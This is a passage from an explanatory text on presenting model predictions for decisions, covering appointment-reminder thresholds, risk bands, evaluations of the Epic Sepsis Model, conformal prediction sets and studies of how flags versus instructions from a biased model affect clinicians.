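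The effect of a call also varies between patients. Calling the woman without transport would lower her risk only from 60% to 55%. That prevents one in 12 of her misses, so her threshold is 4 / (1/12 × 40) = 1.2, or 120%, and no probability is high enough to justify the call. Calling the forgetful man would lower his risk from 30% to 10%. That prevents two-thirds of his misses, so his threshold is 15% and he is worth calling. The clinic will rarely know *e* for each patient and will probably use an average, but a receptionist who sees probabilities can make an exception for someone she knows has no way of getting to the clinic.

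She can make only 20 calls, so if 35 patients are above the threshold, she calls the 20 with the highest probabilities. A ranking would identify the same 20, but the clinic can also use the probabilities to work out what the limit costs. If the patient in 21st place has a 28% risk, one more call would save $5.60 and cost $4, so the manager might find her more time. On a day when only 12 patients are above 20%, she can stop after 12, because the next eight calls would cost more than they saved.

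This assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. If the model's percentages are twice as high as they should be, a patient shown at 30% has a 15% risk, and a $4 call saves $3. The clinic would lose money on every patient shown between 20% and 40%.

### Low, medium and high

Many systems use several thresholds to sort probabilities into a few risk categories. In some US courts, judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), the tool gives judges scores from 1 to 6 for a defendant's risk of new criminal activity and of failing to appear in court, plus a yes-or-no flag for a high risk of arrest on a new violent charge.

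*Forks Over Knives* (2020) acknowledges that bands can make judges' decisions more consistent, since judges might interpret a raw probability in different ways. But bands discard information. For example, a developer might use "high risk" for everything from 50% to 99%. The paper also cites research that found little evidence that bands lead to better-informed decisions.

The word "high" is also misleading when the outcome is rare. *Forks Over Knives* gives the example of a 4.9% failure-to-appear rate. If a tool labelled defendants "high risk" because they were twice as likely as average to miss court, about nine in ten of them would still appear.

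Bands can also hide the difference that matters to the user. Suppose the clinic uses "low" for risks below 10%, "medium" for 10% to 30% and "high" for anything above. Its 20% threshold for calling is in the middle of the medium band. Patients at 12% and 28% would both be "medium", but calling the first loses $1.60 on average and calling the second gains $1.60. Bands can help the receptionist only if at least one boundary is where her decision changes.

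Experiments show that people interpret risk words very differently. Harris (2022) reports three studies of how ear, nose and throat surgeons describe the risks of surgery. The surgeons preferred phrases such as "high risk" but varied widely in which ones they used. They also disagreed among themselves about what the ten most common phrases meant. Laypeople disagreed even more and took the phrases to mean higher risks than the surgeons did. In the third study, laypeople typically couldn't come up with phrases that distinguished between the low probabilities involved. These studies tested conversational phrases, but people can also interpret "high risk" differently when a screen shows only those words.

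Criminal justice has the same problem. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* reports that many users prefer labels, though professionals may differ widely over what "high risk" means. Two similar tools for assessing people who have committed sexual offences may also put the same person in different risk bands.

Percentages don't remove all ambiguity. *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format* describes an experiment by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judged a psychiatric patient more likely to commit violence within six months of leaving hospital when they read "10 out of 100" than when they read "10%".

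Some clinicians prefer percentages. *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* asked clinicians about a tool that estimates suicide risk after self-harm. Eleven of them (73%) preferred percentages to labels, and some criticized labels as misleading and outdated. But they wanted clearer guidance on how to interpret the numbers, and more than half thought the tool underestimated the risk for one of two fictional patients.

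None of these studies compared the decisions that judges or clinicians made on the same cases when shown bands and when shown percentages. The evidence that labels are ambiguous is therefore much stronger than the evidence that percentages improve decisions.

A screen can show both a score and the probability it corresponds to. The child protection tool that Grimon and Mills tested in Colorado prominently displayed the household's highest score. A chart below it showed the share of children at each score who were removed from home within two years. Workers could use the score as a quick summary and check the chart to see what it meant. The trial didn't test the chart separately, so we don't know how much it contributed to the results. Placement probably matters, because people often ignore numerical guidelines that accompany a text, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues note in their work on verbal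 probabilities. A label such as "high (30%)" is harder to misread than "high" with a key on another page.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals across the United States have used a score with a threshold to warn staff about sepsis, and the results have depended heavily on both the score and the threshold. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) call the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records company Epic Systems, "perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care".

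Every 15 minutes, the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the first version's score as the percent chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold. According to MedCity News (2021), lowering the threshold produces more alerts, but raising it may miss some patients. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, set its threshold at 6. The model therefore produced something close to a probability, but a nurse who saw only the alert learned only which category the patient was in.

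*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Its figures give the following results for a threshold of 6.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
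| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis (the positive predictive value), so staff had about seven false alarms for every true one. MedCity News reported a concern that the repeated warnings caused nurses "moral distress" because each one left them wondering whether they were failing the patient.

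In a reply reported by TechTarget, Epic said the researchers had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net" and had ignored the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms. According to figures from Epic in CAP Today, the positive predictive value rose from 16% at a threshold of 4% to 50% at a threshold of 40%. But raising the threshold can't increase the number of cases caught, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them at a threshold of 6.

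The underlying problem was that the scores didn't separate patients with sepsis from those without it very well. Wong and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, and choosing a different threshold wouldn't change it.

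Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who might otherwise have been missed. Wong and colleagues counted the same 183 as patients who had not received timely antibiotics. That is about one in every 38 alerts. Whether it justifies the other 37 depends on the same comparison that the receptionist makes. It may well do so if checking a patient takes two minutes and early treatment often saves a life, but it may not if each check takes a nurse away from somebody sicker. An overall figure can also make a threshold look better than it is, because the 12% covers everyone who scored 6 or more. Patients who scored exactly 6 probably had a lower risk, and they would be the ones to stop triggering alerts if the hospital raised the threshold slightly.

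Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the model's lower measured accuracy to how Epic defined the target. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognize, and when.

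A later evaluation of 77,000 adults at the same health system supports this explanation. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had been tested or treated for sepsis, by which time clinicians already suspected it. Dutta and colleagues cite an analysis in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, once the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment. Even a correct alert doesn't help a doctor decide whether to order antibiotics if she has already ordered them.

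A threshold can become unsuitable even if nobody changes it, as happened with a sepsis model during Covid-19. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although there were 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

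The researchers didn't check how many of these alerts were correct. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may really have been at risk. Either way, the staff had more alerts to handle. Under Google's rule, the threshold counts as changing, because the patients and the nurses' available time could both change within weeks.

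Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organizations were still using the original. These figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

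Version 2 was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It also held up much better when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. But the same score meant different things at different hospitals. The table shows the threshold each health system would need to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

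| Health system | Threshold score | AUC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 6.7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 4.0 |

A threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the fewest false alarms, because sepsis was rarer there. Each health system therefore has to choose its threshold from its own results.

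Users can also mistake the score, which runs from 0 to 100, for a probability. Dutta and colleagues, who tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, note that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Staff who used the original version may have learned to read its score as a percentage, and the new score looks the same. If they put the new score into a formula like the clinic's, they would get the wrong threshold.

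The study at Mass General Brigham covered 198,494 hospital visits during which staff couldn't see the model's scores. A threshold of 9 gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms. At that threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18. This supports Harrell's point that one built-in decision doesn't suit everybody, even within a single health system.

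At every threshold, no more than half the flagged patients had sepsis, so a nurse who reads the alert as "this patient has sepsis" will be wrong more often than right. She can still use it as a prompt to check the patient. Dutta and colleagues found that the model had a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, meaning for users who would accept many false alarms to catch one case.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether researchers count patients or alerts. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine both ways. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, and a version of the model that the hospitals had not adjusted.

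Judging each hospitalization by its highest relevant score gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alarms for every true one. Judging the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alarms for every true one. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences, because she has to respond to an alert without knowing whether a higher score will follow. The count per hospitalization is more relevant to a manager deciding how many patients to put on a watchlist.

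Hospitals can send fewer alerts by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend this and found that an eight-hour pause would cut the total substantially, though it can't make the alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same pause lowered the AUC to 0.53, almost the level of guessing. They think early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had muted the alerts that would have mattered. A hospital should therefore test the model with the muting rule it plans to use, because staff will receive only the alerts that remain.

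These accuracy figures don't measure whether the alerts help patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the Epic model improves outcomes. It was a before-and-after comparison, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. They consider the study highly prone to bias, partly because greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

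Harrell's advice to show probabilities is hard to follow completely here. Nobody can watch a new percentage for every patient every 15 minutes, so the system needs a threshold for interrupting a nurse. But the alert could include a figure based on the hospital's own records, as the Colorado chart did for each score. At Mass General Brigham, an alert at the threshold of 9 could show that about 11 in 100 patients who reach this score develop sepsis. A nurse could weigh that against what she sees at the bedside and would be less likely to mistake the alert for a diagnosis.

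## Offering several answers, a range or a ranking

A category, a number or a probability gives the user one answer, which is misleading when another answer is almost as likely and calls for a different action. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a doctor who assesses skin conditions from photographs patients send in. Suppose a model gives one rash these probabilities (the figures are invented): eczema 0.55, ringworm 0.25, psoriasis 0.12, scabies 0.05 and a rare skin cancer 0.03. If the screen shows only "eczema", the doctor may prescribe a steroid cream, which can make ringworm worse.

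Instead of a single condition, the model could give the user a short list of possible ones. If it is predicting a quantity, it could give a range. A ranking may be enough if users can act on only a fixed number of cases. Sometimes the model should give no answer.

### Building a prediction set

A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a stated rate. For example, developers might want lists that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. They usually make these lists with conformal prediction. A common variant, split conformal prediction, works with an already trained model.

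1. They set aside 99 photographs that they did not use in training and for which they know the diagnosis.
2. They give each photograph a nonconformity score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the true condition. If a patient had psoriasis and the model gave psoriasis 0.70, the score is 0.30.
3. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off. The position comes from (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.82.
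4. For a new photograph, they keep every condition with a probability of at least 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

The doctor's list for the rash is therefore eczema and ringworm. If a clearer photograph gave eczema a probability of 0.93, the list would contain only eczema. If a photograph gave probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the list would contain three conditions, so she can tell from a longer list that the model is less certain.

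This works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. The new patient's score is unknown until the diagnosis is known, but in 90 of those positions it is no higher than the cut-off, so the true condition is on the list.

The method's main attraction is that it doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Raw probabilities from neural networks are often badly calibrated, and calibrating them across many categories takes a great deal of data. With a poor model, the lists still contain the right answer 90% of the time, but they are longer. Asking for more certainty also lengthens the lists. At 100%, as *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out, the list would contain every possible answer and be useless.

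### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 80% of the photographs are sharp and their lists contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, while the other 20% are blurred and their lists contain it 70% of the time. The overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. But when a doctor looks at a blurred photograph, there is a 30% chance that the list omits the right diagnosis, though she probably thinks the chance is 10%. No method can guarantee 90% for every individual case without making assumptions about the data.

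The clinic is an extreme example. Patients miss one appointment in ten, so giving everybody the one-item list "will attend" would meet the 90% target but be wrong about every patient the receptionist needs to call.

The rate also depends on which cases the developers happened to set aside. With 99 cases, the rate users get will typically be about three percentage points above or below 90%. With 9,999, the difference shrinks to about 0.3 points. If the patients change, for instance because the service opens to children, the guarantee no longer holds until the developers repeat the procedure with new cases.

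Hullman and colleagues complain that published work sometimes describes these guarantees as "personalized" or "individualized". Wording that encourages this is easy to find. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* says that a patient whose 95% set contains two diseases has one or the other "with 95% probability". *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* recommends the method for personalized health care because it gives a bound for each individual. Even researchers make the equivalent mistake with 95% confidence intervals, so a doctor with a minute per patient is unlikely to avoid it.

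As with the 30% chance of rain, the fix is to state what the percentage is a share of. The longer statement "Across all patients, about 90 in 100 of these lists contain the right diagnosis" is accurate, unlike "90% certain".

### Do prediction sets help people decide?

The clearest evidence that offering several answers can improve people's decisions comes from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 450 people to nine groups of 50, three for each of three tasks. For each task, one group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely answers, and the third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often, and showed the answers unranked and without probabilities.

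The table gives the gains in accuracy from conformal sets in standard deviations.

| Task | Average items in conformal set | Gain over no help | Gain over three answers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | No clear difference |
| Choose the emotion in a Reddit comment | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | No clear difference |
| Classify a name in a Wikipedia sentence | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Faster than both other groups |

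All six gains in accuracy were statistically significant. On the emotion task, people averaged 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists of three answers. Unlike the fixed lists, conformal sets could contain a single answer, and they seem to have helped most when they did. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with slightly longer sets (2.77 items on average), accuracy fell to 56.9%, though they hadn't planned this comparison.

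In the emotion task, people often missed the right answer even when the set contained it. The sets included the right answer about 92% of the time, but people gave it only 59% of the time. The model's first choice was right 67% of the time, so people with a set would have done better on average by copying it. The model alone also did better on the Wikipedia task. The researchers didn't test a group that saw only the first choice, so their results show that a conformal set is better than a fixed list of three, but not that it is better than a single answer.

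*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people labelled images when they saw no prediction, the model's first choice with its probability, its top ten choices with their probabilities, or a conformal prediction set. The 600 participants each labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of the images had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost. People got about seven images right without help and about ten with any of the three displays.

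On easy images, conformal sets did no better than the other displays and sometimes did worse. The model's first choice was correct for every easy image in the study, so extra options could only distract people. Sets were most useful for hard, corrupted images. The model's first choice was right for one of the 20 such images, its top ten included the right label for eight, and the sets included it for 18. But those sets contained about 60 labels on average, so people had a lot to search through. People also didn't seem to notice the benefit, since they were willing to pay about the same for each display.

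The sets' high rate on the corrupted images was partly luck. The guarantee didn't apply to those images, because the researchers had calibrated the method on clean ones. One of the experimenters says in a blog post, *conformal prediction and people* (2024), that the results are more informative for situations where sets hold up well under unexpected changes, and doubts that people would know in practice when sets do.

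Lists can also include answers that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical cell images with the labels several experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones.

### When equal coverage widens the gap

A 90% average can hide a much lower rate for some groups. Calibrating each group separately makes every group's lists contain the right answer 90% of the time, but it made outcomes less equal when Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested it on another 600 people in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024).

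In one of the study's three tasks, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose that person's occupation from 20 options. The model was most accurate for photographs of younger people. Ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and by 8% for photographs of older people. Calibrating the sets separately for each age group raised the odds by 37% for the younger group but lowered them by 9% for the older one.

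To reach 90% for a group on which the model is weak, the method has to add more options to the lists. Longer lists contain the right answer more often but make it harder to pick out. Most of the results for individual age groups could be due to chance, but separate calibration also increased the inequality in both other tasks. The researchers recommend giving groups lists of similar length instead. Some groups' lists would then omit the right answer more often, so a hospital would still need to check what happens to those patients.

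### Choosing from the list

A doctor who has a list of two conditions still has to decide what to do. With calibrated probabilities and no other information, she could find the best decision by weighting the harm of each possible error by its probability, as in the clinic's threshold formula. But the list "eczema, ringworm" doesn't show which condition is more likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way to use a prediction set is therefore underdefined, and they describe several ways people might use one.

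- **Checking a judgment.** The doctor makes her own diagnosis and sees whether it is on the list.
- **Narrowing the options.** She looks at the list first and considers only what is on it.
- **Avoiding the worst outcome.** She chooses the action that does the least harm if the worst condition on the list turns out to be the true one. Here, she might test for ringworm before prescribing a steroid.

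Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported using the first approach, and others the second. The third is the best policy for someone who knows only the list and its coverage rate and wants to limit the worst case.

The ideal length of a list depends on how people choose from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) illustrates this with two simulated users, an expert who always recognizes the right answer if it is on the list and a guesser who picks an item at random. If lists of two included the right answer 90% of the time and lists of five included it 98% of the time, switching to the longer lists would raise the expert's accuracy from 90% to 98% but lower the guesser's from 45% to about 20%. Real users are somewhere in between, so a team can't choose sensibly between the two lengths until it has watched them work.

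A list can also be dangerous because the cut-off ignores how much harm each error would do. In the rash example, skin cancer had a probability of 0.03 and wasn't on the list. If that probability is roughly right, it may well justify a referral. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out critical conditions, which is where this omission would do the most harm. A team could give serious conditions a lower cut-off, or display them separately whenever their probability is above a level the doctors have chosen.

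### Ranges for quantities

The clinic's manager wants to know how many of tomorrow's 200 appointments will go unused, so she can decide how many slots to double-book. A regression model predicts 20. The developers can turn this into a range with almost the same procedure as before. They take 99 past days and use the size of each day's error as its nonconformity score. If the 90th smallest error is seven appointments, the range for tomorrow is 13 to 27.

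The range shows uncertainty that "20" leaves out, which helps the manager see that double-booking 20 slots would be risky. But as with a prediction set, the 90% is an average over days, and the actual number may fall outside the range much more often in school holidays. This simple version also has the same width every day, however unusual the bookings are.

A range also doesn't show which of its values are likely. In the earlier example, where videos get either 5 views or 75, a range of 5 to 75 would always be right, but most people would probably guess that a typical video gets about 40.

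A quantile dotplot, which researchers developed for bus-arrival predictions, shows more of this detail. It represents a forecast as a small number of dots, each standing for an equally likely outcome. If an app predicts that a bus will come in 10 minutes and its dotplot has 20 dots, each dot represents a 5% chance.

| Minutes until the bus comes | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
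| Number of dots | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A passenger who reaches the stop in seven and a half minutes will miss the bus in two cases out of 20, or 10% of the time. If she gets there a minute later, she will miss it in five cases out of 20, or 25% of the time. She might accept that risk on her way home but not on her way to a job interview. She couldn't work out either figure from the forecast's 90% range, which is 7 to 14 minutes. By counting the dots, each passenger can set her own threshold.

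Dots take up more space than a range and take longer to read, so they make most sense when people's thresholds differ. The clinic's manager makes the same decision every day and might be better off with a single figure, such as the number of slots she can double-book with a 5% risk of running out of room. The prediction-set experiments described above all used categories, so they don't show whether ranges improve decisions about quantities.

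### Rankings for a fixed number of actions

A ranking is enough for the receptionist to choose 20 patients to call if every call costs the same and is equally likely to work, because the best 20 are then the 20 at highest risk. She doesn't need a range or a probability. Badly calibrated scores can still give the right order, so the team doesn't have to calibrate the model. This makes ranking the least demanding task type that can support her decision.

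The measure does have to cover the part of the ranking that the user acts on. The AUC, which the hospitals used to judge the sepsis model, measures how well a model orders all the cases, but the receptionist calls only the first 20 patients. Suppose 20 of tomorrow's 200 patients will miss their appointments. Model A puts ten of them in its top 20 and scatters the other ten at random through the rest of the list. Model B spreads all 20 evenly through its top 80, which puts five in the top 20. Model B has the higher AUC, 0.83 against 0.72, but Model A lets the receptionist reach twice as many of the patients who need a call. The team should compare models by how many missed appointments they place in the top 20.

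A ranking also doesn't show whether the calls are worth making. Suppose that on two days, as in the earlier example, a call costs $4 and prevents half of misses, and an unused slot costs $40.

| | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk among the top 20 | 45% | 9% |
| Saved by 20 calls | $180 | $36 |
| Cost of 20 calls | $80 | $80 |
| Result | $100 gained | $44 lost |

On both mornings the receptionist sees 20 names in order. Even the patient at the top of Friday's list will probably turn up, so she would do better to spend the time on something else. After a few weeks of seeing the "top" patients come anyway, she might also stop trusting the list, even though its order was perfect.

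Positions from different lists can't be compared, either. If the receptionist takes over the calls for a second clinic, she can't tell whether its fifth patient should come before her own twelfth. A patient's position can also change over time even if his risk doesn't. If seven riskier patients book for the same day, he drops from 18th to 25th.

The clinic can keep a simple ranking and avoid most of these problems by drawing a line across the list where calls stop being worthwhile. On Monday the line would be below the 20th name, and on Friday it might be above the first. But the team needs calibrated probabilities, at least around the threshold, to know where to draw the line.

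### Giving no answer

A prediction set that contains every possible answer doesn't answer the question, and this happens easily when there are only two possible answers. If the clinic used a cut-off of 0.18, a patient with a 30% risk of missing the appointment would get the list "will attend, will miss". That list wouldn't help the receptionist decide whether to call, whereas she would have called if she had seen the 30% risk. Prediction sets are therefore a poor choice for most yes-or-no questions.

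More often, developers choose a level of confidence below which the model withholds its answer or flags it for a person to check. This can make the model look better than it is. Suppose a model is right in 85% of cases overall. If it withholds its answer in the least certain fifth, it might be right in 95% of the cases it answers and would have been right in only 45% of the rest (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%). Somebody must have time to handle the withheld cases, which are no easier than before. At the clinic, a fifth of the patients is 40 people, twice as many as the receptionist can call.

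How people respond to such flags may depend on what kind of mistake the model makes. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) asked 130 online workers to check a model that labelled animals as cats or dogs. Each worker had 18 seconds to correct each of five grids of 15 labelled pictures. Five labels in every grid were wrong. Labels had a yellow border if the model's confidence was below 80%, including all five wrong ones, and a green border if it was higher.

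For half the workers, the mistakes were mislabeled cats and dogs. For the other half, they were animals such as squirrels, which the model had no category for. The workers knew that the model could handle only cats and dogs.

| Result | Flagged cats and dogs | Flagged other animals |
|---|---|---|
| How well workers felt they understood the model's process (out of 5) | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| Mistakes corrected per grid (out of 5) | 4.57 | 4.25 |
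| Time to correct a mistake | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |

The workers who saw squirrels responded faster and felt they understood the model better, but they corrected fewer mistakes. The two groups didn't clearly differ in how well they thought the model performed or how willing they were to rely on it. Harris and colleagues suggest that the workers who saw squirrels may have become complacent because the flags made such obvious sense, but warn that the difference in corrections was small and could be due to chance.

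Both groups saw flags, so the experiment didn't test whether flags are better than no flags. The paper cites an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, which was an unpublished manuscript at the time. In that comparison, people performed better and decided faster with a model that reported low confidence on its errors than with one that always reported high confidence.

The flags in the experiment also marked every mistake. Some workers noticed this and checked only the yellow pictures, which worked here but would miss errors in a system with less reliable flags. Others didn't trust the green borders and checked all 15 pictures. One said that having to do so "defeats the purpose of the algorithm". To choose between these strategies, users need to know how often unflagged answers are wrong, which a yellow border doesn't show.

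## Choosing between a finding, a recommendation and a written answer

Most of the outputs on the clinic's screen so far have described the patient. The screen could instead use the same forecast to show the receptionist what to do. "30% chance of missing the 9:40 appointment" is a finding, and "Phone this patient" is a recommendation. A written answer might combine the two in a paragraph that gives reasons.

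A recommendation such as "Phone this patient" depends on the clinic's threshold as well as the forecast. The clinic based that threshold on costs and the average effect of a call, so the recommendation can be wrong for someone like the woman without transport even if her forecast is right.

*Owning Decisions*, a paper on responsibility for AI-supported decisions, argues that a system can't recommend actions without presupposing value judgments. It calls systems "descriptive" if they supply evidence and leave the choice of action to a person. Systems that recommend actions are usually called "prescriptive". The paper acknowledges that descriptive outputs aren't neutral either. Somebody chose to have the clinic's screen flag likely absences and not, say, patients who have waited eleven weeks, and a flag needs a threshold just as a recommendation does.

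| Output | What the receptionist still has to do |
|---|---|
| "30% chance of missing the appointment" | Decide whether the risk justifies a call, a text message or nothing |
| "Phone this patient" | Accept or refuse, without seeing the forecast or the costs behind it |
| A paragraph with reasons | Work out which sentences are forecast, fact and advice, and then decide |

### Flags and instructions in an emergency

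Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether the form of a biased model's output matters. The participants were 438 clinicians recruited from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts recruited through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. For each emergency, the researchers randomly varied across participants whether the summary described the man as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

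One group decided without AI. The other four saw output from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained further to create a biased and an unbiased version. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. Two of these groups saw instructions, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other two saw a flag for risk of violence when the model suggested the police, and no message when it suggested medical help.

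The table shows how identity changed the odds that a participant called the police. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If participants call the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 corresponds to about 40% for African-American men.

| Group | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Non-experts: African-American | Non-experts: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
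| Biased model, instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased model, flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the instructions from the biased model produced statistically significant disparities. Overall, an instruction from this model to call the police multiplied the odds of doing so by 2.8 among clinicians and 3.8 among non-experts, while its flags had no detectable effect on either group.

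The flags therefore prevented harm by having little influence. Non-experts didn't clearly respond to flags from the unbiased model either, so a good model might not have helped them much. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased model's flags, which raised their odds of calling the police by a factor of 1.6. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased model because it produced flags unreasonably often.

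The case for flags is weaker than it looks in the table, because the researchers analysed each group separately. A rough calculation from their published intervals suggests that people really did follow instructions more than flags, but the difference in racial disparity among clinicians (1.54 against 1.12) could easily be due to chance. The difference for Muslim men is clearer. The summaries also stated race and religion explicitly, which may have made participants more careful than a name or an accent would. The study measured only whether decisions differed by identity, not whether they were right.

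*Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* (Nadis, 2022) reports an explanation from Hammaad Adam, the study's lead author. He thinks an instruction leaves little room for doubt, whereas a flag lets people consider the situation for themselves. He suggests that an employer might see "possible lack of experience" on a job application instead of "reject this applicant". The employer can check the flag against the applicant's CV, just as participants could check "risk of violence" against the call summary, but "reject" gives her nothing specific to look for.

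### The AI Clinician

Medical treatment often involves many more options than the two in the hotline decision, and the patient's response to one dose affects the choice of the next. In intensive care, doctors treat sepsis with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI Clinician, a well-known research model, recommends doses of both. For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from the records of 18,143 patients.

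1. The developers divide each patient's stay into four-hour steps and collect the vital signs, laboratory results and treatments for each step.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts these snapshots of patients into 750 groups of similar ones, called states.
3. The developers sort past doses into five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. For each state *s* and action *a*, an algorithm estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), which reflects how likely the patient is to survive after that action if the best available actions follow. Values run from −100 to 100.
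5. For a new patient, the model finds her state and recommends the action with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Nobody can check an individual recommendation, even afterwards, because a patient's record shows how she did on the treatment she received, not on the one the model would have chosen. Researchers can only estimate how well the model's recommendations would work overall, by giving more weight to past patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the model would have. Critics have questioned that method, and nobody had tested the model prospectively on patients when Sivaraman and colleagues ran their study.

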